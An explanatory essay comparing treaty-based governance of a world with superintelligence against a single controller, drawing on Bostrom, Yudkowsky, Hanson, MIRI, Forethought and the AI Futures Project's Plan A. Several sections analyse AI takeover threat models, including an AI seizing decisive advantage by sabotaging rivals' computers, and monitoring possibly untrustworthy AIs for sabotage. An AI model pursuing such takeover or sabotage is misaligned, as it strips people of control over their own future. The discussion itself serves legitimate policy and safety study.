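# Governing a world after superintelligence by shared treaty instead of a single controller

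## What would it mean to govern a world after superintelligence by treaty?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who expect it also expect that the first company or state to build it, or the AI itself, could end up controlling everything. Governing by treaty would mean that several powers, none able to command the rest, instead agree on common rules and a way to uphold them, and keep revising both as the powers themselves change. The terms used to discuss this come partly from speculation about intelligent machines and partly from international law, and some are ambiguous.

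### The Singularity and what might follow it

The best-known prediction of a sudden break comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, meaning a point past which our existing models of the world are no use. He thought AI might bring it about, but so might large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and machines so close that the people count as superhuman, or biological improvements to the brain.

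The core of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up the making of better AI and capability rises very fast. The argument leaves out the timing, though, and if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, capability could rise slowly instead. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which is a reason to be cautious about the dates in this literature.

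Speed matters politically because a small head start becomes an enormous one if the front-runner improves in weeks while its rivals take years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the relevant chapter run by Katja Grace (2014), considered historical examples. One member cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and many local allies were largely responsible, to which a later commenter answered that an AI could find local allies too. The American atomic monopoly of 1945 was also hard to interpret. Perhaps the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once, but the Soviet Union had already survived the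 loss of most of its manufacturing to the German invasion. Grace also pointed out that the United States was a large fraction of the world to begin with, and a small group would have found domination much harder.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This disagreement matters for a treaty because a power that can already dominate the others does not need their agreement.

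The parties might not all be human, either. Some might be posthumans, beings descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. Becoming posthuman is the declared aim of transhumanists, who want to use genetic engineering, AI and other technologies to augment humanity radically, according to *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of their ideas about world order. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) argues that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. Some parties might also be digital minds, which run on computers and could be AIs with interests of their own or emulations of human brains. Vinge expected that such minds would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves, and that our ideas of good and evil would fit them badly because those ideas assume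 separate and fairly fixed individuals. Contracts and treaties rest on the same assumption, since they need parties who still recognisably exist when an obligation falls due.

### The singleton

Bostrom calls a world with one agency in charge a "singleton". He developed the idea partly on the mailing list of the Extropians, whom *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as a 1990s online group of techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists. Other members included the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice on the dangers of AI.

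In November 1998 Yudkowsky claimed, in a post titled *SI: Singleton and programming*, that ideal efficiency would require a single "Post-Singularity Entity" in all of existence. Anders Sandberg had asked what the efficiency was for, and Yudkowsky answered, "Ya got me". Two days later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition of "singleton", but said that it need not have one mind and could contain a great many independent ones, including human minds. Its distinguishing feature was that it would avoid waste on a global scale, such as the race to colonise space that Hanson had modelled, in which competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. The concept did not specify a singleton's goal, which might even be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own ends without coercion.

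Peter McCluskey, a critic on the list, replied that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government", and that if the words sounded odd together, it was probably because it is hard to satisfy all one's desires at once. The label must have been provocative there, since *The Extropian Creed* describes the vast majority of Extropians as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

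Bostrom answered that a person can be free of coercion without getting everything they want. If people lived as uploads (minds transferred from brains to computers), he wrote, the singleton could arrange their world so that they had no physical means of injuring or robbing one another, and no group could forcibly stop another from forming its own community. To Hanson, this sounded like what economists call "Pareto optimality", a state in which no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. One could describe such a world as optimising something, whereas ours looks more like a set of agents in conflict.

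Bostrom is right that a rule built into the physics of a simulated world needs no police. But someone must first decide what counts as injury or property, and the uploads in the example have no say in that decision. McCluskey's word "government" still seems to fit whoever makes it.

Some years later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. The machine might enforce a few basic conditions, such as security, and stay so far in the background that the world's inhabitants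 hardly noticed it. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom's most surprising example has no ruler. It starts with a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts benefit from joining, and eventually everyone does. He counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of world society.

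By the same reasoning, a treaty could be a singleton. If every power joined and enforcement worked, the treaty order could solve global coordination problems, which Bostrom says all singletons can do. It would also need to be secure against its own members. A treaty that a strong party can leave or overturn does not meet the first of his two conditions for a singleton, however well it works in the meantime.

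Both a tyrant and a universally accepted code of conduct count as singletons, so calling an order a singleton means that the world can coordinate but doesn't specify much about who decides. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some type, but someone could accept that and still care a great deal about which type. It is more useful to ask who could overrule a party that refused to comply, and whether the parties could overrule the enforcer, than to ask whether a proposed order is a treaty or a singleton.

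### What a treaty is, and what "living" adds

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. It resembles a contract, but no court or police force can enforce it in the same way. If a builder takes a client's money and never builds the house, the client can sue without the builder's consent, a court can order repayment, and officers of the state can seize the builder's property if the builder doesn't pay. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its rulings. States mostly keep treaties because keeping them is useful, because a reputation for breaking them is damaging, and because the other parties can retaliate.

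So "binding" means that a breach is a legal wrong, not that anyone can prevent it. Norms and voluntary codes of conduct are looser than binding agreements. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), in a paper on the future of international norms, defines norms as a community's shared expectations about appropriate behaviour, and observes that voluntary codes sometimes prepare the way for formal agreements. States also do not make all the rules. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses "governance" broadly to include companies, non-governmental organisations and cross-border norms.

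Superintelligence strains all of this in a way earlier technologies did not. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theorists of governance have always assumed that governors and governed are cognitively comparable, and that much of the theory depends on this assumption. Voters can hold a minister to account because they can roughly follow what the minister is doing. Similarly, parties to a treaty have to understand what they are signing and recognise when another party has broken it. If one signatory thinks far better than the rest, their consent may mean less than its own because they may understand less of what they are signing.

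The other strain is change, because most treaties assume that the parties will be much the same sort of thing in thirty years as they are today. A living treaty is any agreement designed to be reinterpreted and amended as its parties and circumstances change. Judges already read the European Convention on Human Rights in a similar way, as a "living instrument". In writing on the Singularity, Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement* comes close to this idea. It sets out principles for building consensus on a body of recommendations about advanced AI, rewarding people who point out omissions, halting development when developers do not uphold the recommendations, and consolidating progress in law. It treats revision and enforcement as one subject, which seems right, because a treaty may soon be out of date if nobody can amend it, but it cannot bind the parties if they are free to reinterpret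 it at will.

### From one controller to none

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "AI monotheism" for a future in which one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level) controls the world, and "AI polytheism" for a more or less stable balance among many AGIs. *The polarity problem* similarly distinguishes a unipolar outcome, shaped by one superintelligence, from a multipolar outcome, shaped by several that cooperate or fight. Most treaty proposals fall between these extremes, and neither pair of terms leaves much room for them.

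The arrangement closest to a single controller is a union that the powers enter by consent. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the powers in a multipolar world might unify by treaty after superintelligence arrives. They would avoid wars and arms races, and could settle space without racing each other for it. If enforcement worked, the union would be a singleton with many members.

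A little further along the range, the parties create an enforcer but keep the means to resist it. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that controls advanced computing hardware and AI models and can cut off access to them. States would also monitor the hardware and keep powers of their own, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases, because an enforcer strong enough to restrain everyone might become a ruler. Rivals could also promise one another a share of future power or resources before any of them has won. Such deals could fall at several points on the range, depending on who would make the winner keep its promise.

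Another kind of treaty is enforced by the parties themselves. The most developed drafts are arms-control agreements, which aim to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, rather than govern the world after it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Under *Article I* of a sample treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each party bans such development at home and helps, or at least does not impede, reasonable measures by the others to stop it in countries that have not joined. Vinge argued that prohibition is hopeless because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures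 somebody else gets there first. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but it applies to a treaty only if the parties can neither bring outsiders into the agreement nor stop them.

At the far end there is no common authority, and order depends on many powers checking one another. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that a takeover by a single AGI must never become plausible, partly because the prospect alone could give a rival reason to strike first. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched an early version of the alternative in a 2007 talk, part of which a member of Grace's reading group transcribed. He imagined a large "ecology" of AIs and humans under a constitution, with each member having an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. Humans probably could not monitor the AIs, which would think faster, so the AIs would have to monitor each other.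 He said that thinking about this was only beginning and would need economists, psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers.

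## Why might one controlling agent be needed, and what speaks against it?

The main argument for a single controller is that competition among many powers can produce a future that almost none of them wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future". The term covers both good and bad results. It excludes compromises, because powers that bargain and settle on something nobody loves have still chosen it. It also excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a regulated market or an election.

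### What competition selects for

Assadi's historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

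Digital minds could go through something similar much faster. They could copy themselves and edit the copies, and the hardest-working copies would get most of the work. Traits that did not help them compete would tend to disappear, as whales lost their feet. Bostrom's extreme case is a population that stops being conscious because consciousness gives no competitive advantage. A later generation might halt the competition and take charge of the future, but competition would already have shaped the values guiding its choices.

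The race to colonise space that Hanson modelled in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) works the same way. In Assadi's summary, settlers who spend everything on sending out more settlers gradually crowd out those who want to use the resources for anything else. Agents whose main goal is to reproduce might end up controlling most of the universe.

Life today does not look much like this. Many countries keep rules that seem to hurt their economies, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People now live far above subsistence, but if growth has a ceiling, population could eventually catch up with it. Technology also changes too fast for any one way of life to drive out the rest, but if it ever stopped changing, selection would have more time to work. Both points are plausible over very long periods but imply little about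 this century. Settling space may also involve too few generations for much evolution, since going from one settled star to 10²² takes only about 73 doublings. Digital minds, however, could copy themselves far more often than that without leaving the solar system.

Assadi names three things that could stop the process. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could simply ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could while no farming people had ships able to reach them. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability has a floor:

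P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Someone who put each factor at 70% would get a floor of 34%, and the floor drops below 1% only if at least one factor is under about 22%. The estimate assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs, so it has to be lowered to account for the chance that this assumption is false.

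A single controller is one of the three ways out, and a treaty that works is another. Assadi borrows an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Their problem was easier than governing superintelligence, because they could see one another's boats and none of them was likely to become vastly better at fishing overnight. Still, Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, which carries a risk of global tyranny.

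### Weapons in many hands

Another argument for a controller is that deterrence, which can work on a few states with a lot to lose, is less reliable when thousands of groups can do enormous damage. Suppose that 10,000 groups could each build a weapon that kills most of humanity, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one group does so is about 10% a year, and about 95% over thirty years. Without strong defences, somebody has to be able to watch all 10,000 groups. Assadi lists protection from the kind of dangers described in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) among the long-run benefits of a global government.

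Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a world that reliably prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way of stopping people from doing certain things with their own computers. He imagined a sadist who owns a star system full of captive digital minds. One reader suggested that the neighbours could threaten the owner with giant lasers, and Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside the system. The reader answered that a healthy society could check roughly what its members did with their resources.

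Policing and inspection have to cover everyone, but a single agent does not have to control them. Several powers could each police their own territory and admit one another's inspectors, though any power that refused inspection would leave a gap. A single global enforcer would leave no such gaps, but if it were itself the danger, nobody would be left to deal with it.

### When nobody can stop the leader

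People who do not want a single controller may get one anyway. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group the option of becoming a singleton. He insisted that whether anyone should take that option was a separate question. An AI that cared nothing for humans would take it unless an agreement already bound it, because controlling everything serves almost any goal better than controlling a little. An AI with better aims might leave people free to run their own lives. Yudkowsky also found competition between rival agents abhorrent, since they would waste most of the universe on weapons and races for territory.

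Hanson replied that if you tell the world you are building an AI that will take over, you have more or less declared total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that he had not attacked anybody, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson seems right about how the project would look to outsiders, who would have to judge it by what it could do to them. Hanson also said that the project might overestimate its strength. If new AIs cannot take over easily, the announcement would start a fight that the project would lose.

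Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions, and that a singleton might be worth wanting if we could choose what kind. If no AI could pull far ahead, Yudkowsky's fallback was for uploads to set up a constitution that gave a majority ultimate control. Their main disagreement was over whether capability would jump a long way in one place.

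Whether one AI could dominate the others depends on how quickly AI improves compared with the gap between competitors. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and everyone's capability doubles every six months. The leader then stays about twice as capable as the runner-up. If capability doubles every week instead, a six-month lead equals 26 doublings, or a factor of about 67 million. The leader would also have to turn ability into power before the others caught up, perhaps by sabotaging their computers, and a leader who could beat any one rival might still lose to all of them together. A close race with slow doubling therefore makes what the previous section called AI polytheism more likely. One difficulty for safety is that security measures that stop a malicious AI from crippling its rivals also stop a benevolent AI from crippling a malicious one.

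### An AI that acts for everyone

Somebody has to decide what a single controller is for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt at a fair answer. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but does not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agree.

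Yudkowsky describes three ways that extrapolating a person's wishes can go wrong. The result may be unpredictable ("spread"), self-contradictory ("muddle"), or so far from the person's present thinking that nobody could explain it to them ("distance"). The AI would consider the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely".

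He did not intend the scheme as a permanent government, and the first extrapolation could replace itself with anything people turned out to want, such as a constitution or a legislature. He also decided against giving each person a separate AI that followed only their wishes, because he thought a collective process could switch to an individual one but not the reverse. Any mistake in the rules between individuals would therefore last forever. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

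The political purpose of extrapolating everyone's values was to give people no reason to fight over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to follow if they were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He could not expect them to adopt his values, and they could not expect him to adopt theirs, but both might agree to extrapolate everyone's. This works for people who suspect they might be mistaken, but not for someone who just wants to own the world, and Yudkowsky sets such people aside.

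A more serious difficulty is that the scheme shares influence over the AI's goal but leaves all the power in one place. A rival government would have to trust the builders to be honest and competent. It couldn't check the result by asking its citizens, because the AI is supposed to act on wishes they do not have yet.

The scheme also works only if those wishes agree enough. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that they would in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that people agree about health and wealth now partly because these help with almost any aim. With far more power, people could pursue what they ultimately care about, and their aims would diverge. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which would not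 appeal to someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters. More reflection might not help, just as two people who set off from the same place will probably be further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the problem remains whether or not moral truths exist independently of us. If they do, careful thinkers might accept them but find them too alien to want to act on. If they don't, there is nothing for everyone's views to converge on, and people can even choose different ways to reflect, such as trusting first intuitions or preferring simple theories. Two convinced utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best.

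Assadi gives reasons for more hope. For instance, a socialist and a conservative may disagree mostly about what works, which better social science could settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many disagreements are like this, and their doubts about the rest seem well founded. But extrapolated volition does not require complete agreement. If people's wishes cohered only on a few prohibitions, such as no engineered plagues and no torture, the AI could enforce those and leave the rest alone. If they did not cohere even on those and the AI shut itself down, every other AI project would continue, along with the competition that the controller was meant to end.

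### Mistakes that nobody can escape

Even a well-meant controller has one set of values, and if those are wrong, people cannot move to a society governed by different ones. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to be compared with, so it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Regimes have often changed because rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not age, and its operators could reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Assadi lists these features as ways humanity might manage to choose its future, but a small group could also use them to choose everyone else's.

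In the 2008 exchange, some readers feared that absolute power would corrupt any singleton. Yudkowsky answered that corruptibility is a human trait, which a well-designed AI need not have, though he agreed that trusting the people who set it up was not simple. That is a fair answer about corruption, but it doesn't address the risk of honest mistakes.

MacAskill gives an argument for a single decision-maker in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), although he generally prefers to spread power out. Suppose the value of the future is the product of how well we do on several separate problems, so that failing at one ruins everything. If ten bodies each handle one problem with an 80% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 11% of the time. A single decision-maker with a 60% chance of getting everything right and a 40% chance of getting everything wrong would be worse at each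 problem taken alone, but far more likely to solve all ten.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a single agent would either solve all the problems or fail at all of them. It is not clear why it would, when the problems include some as different as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of distant galaxies. We would also need to know who the good decision-maker is. MacAskill himself warns that people are bad at judging this, and that they should be especially suspicious if they pick themselves.

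The prospect of a single winner is dangerous before anyone has won because it can give rivals a motive to attack. Suppose a state thinks it has a 10% chance of remaining independent if it waits for a rival to finish a superintelligence, and a 20% chance if it attacks the rival's data centres now. It may attack if it values independence enough to accept a war. Extrapolated volition was meant to remove this motive, since losing the race would matter much less if the winner served everybody. But the state would have to believe this before the AI was running, when there would be the least evidence that it would serve everybody.

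### Can a singleton hold together?

Wolf Tivy argues in his 2023 Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* that a single controller, or singleton, is impossible because no mind or state can stay fully unified. People define their values in terms of the world they know, and acting on those values changes that world. American liberty, for example, was a clear idea in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous partly through its own success. Large systems also need specialised parts, such as armies and intelligence agencies, whose practical interests conflict even when they agree on ultimate values. An outside enemy can force these parts to cooperate, but a singleton has none, so its parts would compete for independence and sometimes fight. War would destroy any values that did not help them win.

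Tivy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent about twenty years trying to design an agent that could provably keep its values, and did not succeed.

The point about factions is good, and Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The mathematical argument is less convincing, because governments have held together for centuries without proving anything about themselves, and a singleton might only need to do somewhat better. Bostrom's singleton can also contain many minds that disagree with each other.

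Even if Tivy is only partly right, his argument weakens the case for a controller. A world government would have to last to prevent an evolutionary future permanently, and Assadi observes that even a million years is only a tiny part of the time in which Earth can support life. This does not automatically favor a treaty, because its members would have factions too. Tivy also does not regard a world without a singleton as safe. He thinks AIs would keep struggling with one another, and humans would go extinct if AGI worked.

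### Many values, and trade between them

Disagreement about values is a problem for extrapolated volition, but it can help when several groups hold power, because they can trade. In the Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a large group that wants a pleasant, recognisably human world and a smaller group that wants as much total happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, so each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. If one group cares about happiness and the other about wisdom, for example, they could build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

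Moral uncertainty is a reason to divide power that does not depend on anyone's right to rule. We may not know which moral view is correct, and the people who hold the correct one can bargain for it only if they have some power. Suppose they are 1% of the population. A single ruler picked at random would have a 1% chance of holding the correct view, but if power were divided among a thousand people picked at random, at least one of them would almost certainly hold it. Real rulers are not picked at random, though, and a thousand people from one party or company might all think alike.

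Two groups have little to trade if each wants as much of the universe as possible for purposes that can't be combined. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both care about worship but worship different gods. Threats are a worse problem than limited trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her. Even if such threats used only a small share of resources, they could destroy most of the value of the future on moral views that give bad things extra weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that the parties could agree on a stable legal system to prevent this. A single controller could forbid such threats, which is probably the best argument for having one on this subject.

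In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill nonetheless concludes that plans to make AI safer by having a single project build superintelligence look worse once we consider how good the future could be. He thinks the more promising versions of these plans divide power within the leading project or country. A coalition of democracies could balance power among its members, or one leading country could spread power across several companies.

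### Losing control without a takeover

Even if power stays dispersed, people may end up with none of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that present trends and incentives alone could lead humans to lose their influence over the systems that run society, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a flowchart to describe one route to catastrophe through the labour market. AI becomes capable enough for wide use and displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. There is no single culprit or defining event. An employer who kept human staff out of kindness would lose business to one who did not, much as hunter-gatherers lost land to farmers.

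If this is right, preventing a takeover is not enough, because a world with many powers could fail even if the balance between them held. But the argument depends on incentives, which people can change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of these scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power declines. People might interrupt that progress. In democracies, workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government that depended on their votes could tax or restrict AI. However, one country would probably struggle to do this for long if its rivals did not.

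A single controller would have no rivals to worry about, so it could choose to slow the growth of AI's influence. But a world government that got its revenue and soldiers from machines would have little need for its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends international coordination and regulation, along with limits on how fast AI's influence grows. For a treaty to provide this, its members would have to agree on how much of their own economies and governments to hand over to AI, as well as stop any one power from taking control.

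## What would a treaty between states contain?

Nobody has written a full treaty for a world that already contains superintelligence, but a few recent texts describe in some detail how states might reach that point. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that forbids superintelligence for now. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of countries build superintelligence together, and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

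| | Scher and colleagues: MIRI agreement | AI Futures Project: Plan A | Forethought: project treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | States that join a coalition | The US and China, later other countries with major AI programmes or a part in making chips | Nine founding members, including the US; others can buy in |
| Main duties | Limit AI training and dangerous research | Publish AI research, allow inspection, stay under a shared capability ceiling | Stop training the most advanced models outside the project |
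| Who decides | The US and China lead | Each country regulates its own companies; governments bargain over disputes | Votes follow shares, and the US holds 52% |
| Benefits for others | Continued use of today's safe AI | Access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth | 10% of shares, cheap access to AI, trade |
| Intended end | No superintelligence until it is safe to build | Aligned AIs take over some powers of government around 2040, then superintelligence | Jointly owned superintelligence under temporary rules |

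Plan A and the Forethought treaty would share power over superintelligence once it exists, though neither would share it equally. The MIRI agreement would only delay superintelligence.

### Forbidding it for now

The MIRI agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. It does not cover how to govern a world in which superintelligence has become safe to build, so the parties would need a second negotiation to decide who builds the first superintelligence, who owns it and who can overrule it. That negotiation could be harder than the first, because by then each party might have a good idea of who would win a race.

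The drafters accept that the agreement has major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the enforcement system could help an authoritarian government. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than the agreement does, and that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous overall.

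Another objection is that no ban would last long enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to Plan A who is not one of its listed authors, gives discouraging precedents. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, which would make a ban harder to enforce. If a university's computers could one day train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have little hope of finding every machine that mattered.

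Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this called for a stricter ban. One wanted governments to dissolve the AI labs and make it illegal to fund AI research, arguing that limits on data centres would not help once somebody published a method that worked on modest hardware. Another suggested using a longer delay to raise human intelligence before anyone tried again. One of Plan A's authors replied that restricting what researchers can tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But he also said that an indefinite halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

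The record of arms control supports setting a deadline. But a deadline helps only if researchers can solve alignment (getting an AI to have the aims its makers intended) in time, and nobody knows whether they can.

An older idea is to restrict war instead of AI. Elias Carayannis and John Draper proposed a Universal Global Peace Treaty, in which states would renounce war before anyone could build a militarised superintelligence. The treaty would limit what states do with a superintelligence, but they would need another agreement about who controls it.

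### What the United States and China would agree to in Plan A

Plan A makes its recommendation through a story. The American president makes only good decisions, while other governments act as Plan A predicts they really would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that benefits them. In the story, the United States and its rival agree in 2029 to stop racing to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

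Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, doubts that the result would look much like a treaty. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compared it to how American and Soviet officials worked together during the Second World War. They were in constant contact about who would do what, rather than relying on a single signed document, even while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials phoning each other about AI in the same way.

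He gave four principles for the deal:

- **Buy time.** AI research continues at something like an ordinary pace, without an intelligence explosion.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their models and what values they put into them, although customers' conversations are supposed to stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** If research is public and nobody is sprinting ahead, companies in many countries can catch up.
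- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

The reason for the last principle is that the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing during the deal. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before, and would end much sooner. Destroying the new data centres would return everyone to roughly where they started. Each side could therefore wreck the other's AI industry, but would lose its own as a result. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

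Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries verify compliance, with no global regulator. Existing companies would still train and sell AI models. In the early 2030s, the United States and China would together raise a shared ceiling on how capable AIs may be. The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts.

The paper argues for that level on the grounds that people could still contain such AIs in guarded data centres even if the AIs turned out to be untrustworthy. Very large numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment, while other AIs and human monitors watched for sabotage. If the alignment work failed, the pause could go on indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade.

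A pause in AI capabilities would not stop economic growth, and unequal growth could upset the balance between the parties. Suppose the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would have grown by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about nine. To address this, Plan A would confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all the parties monitor, and nations would cap growth at one doubling a year. A treaty that began with AI training would therefore also cover the growth of whole economies, a far broader scope than that of any previous arms-control treaty.

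In the scenario, if everyone is very confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them the "sovereignty layer", which Astral Codex Ten explains as the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep the "policy layer" and still make day-to-day decisions. If a leader attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses. In the story, an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but the AIs could also decide to wait until 2100.

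The example is easy because hardly anybody wants a leader to be able to do that. A harder case would be a president who orders a limited strike that lawyers disagree about, or who declares an emergency that half the country thinks is fake. Somebody has to tell the AI what counts as a coup. By the time of the handover, researchers and governments are supposed to have decided how far AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on their own. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country with AIs will probably give them its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs will then bargain over any conflicts. This would share power after superintelligence, but the parties would also hand their ultimate means of self-defence to machines whose instructions they have yet to write.

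### What everyone else would get

Other countries join Plan A after the two main parties have designed it. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

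The distribution of computing power explains this attitude. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, the European Union 5%, and everyone else about 5%. In the scenario, a training method is banned everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thinks it unsafe. Clout must mean something broader than computing power, since China is able to insist that a ban apply to both countries. If it meant computing power alone, the United States could outvote the rest of the world. A government thinking of joining would want to know how much clout it had.

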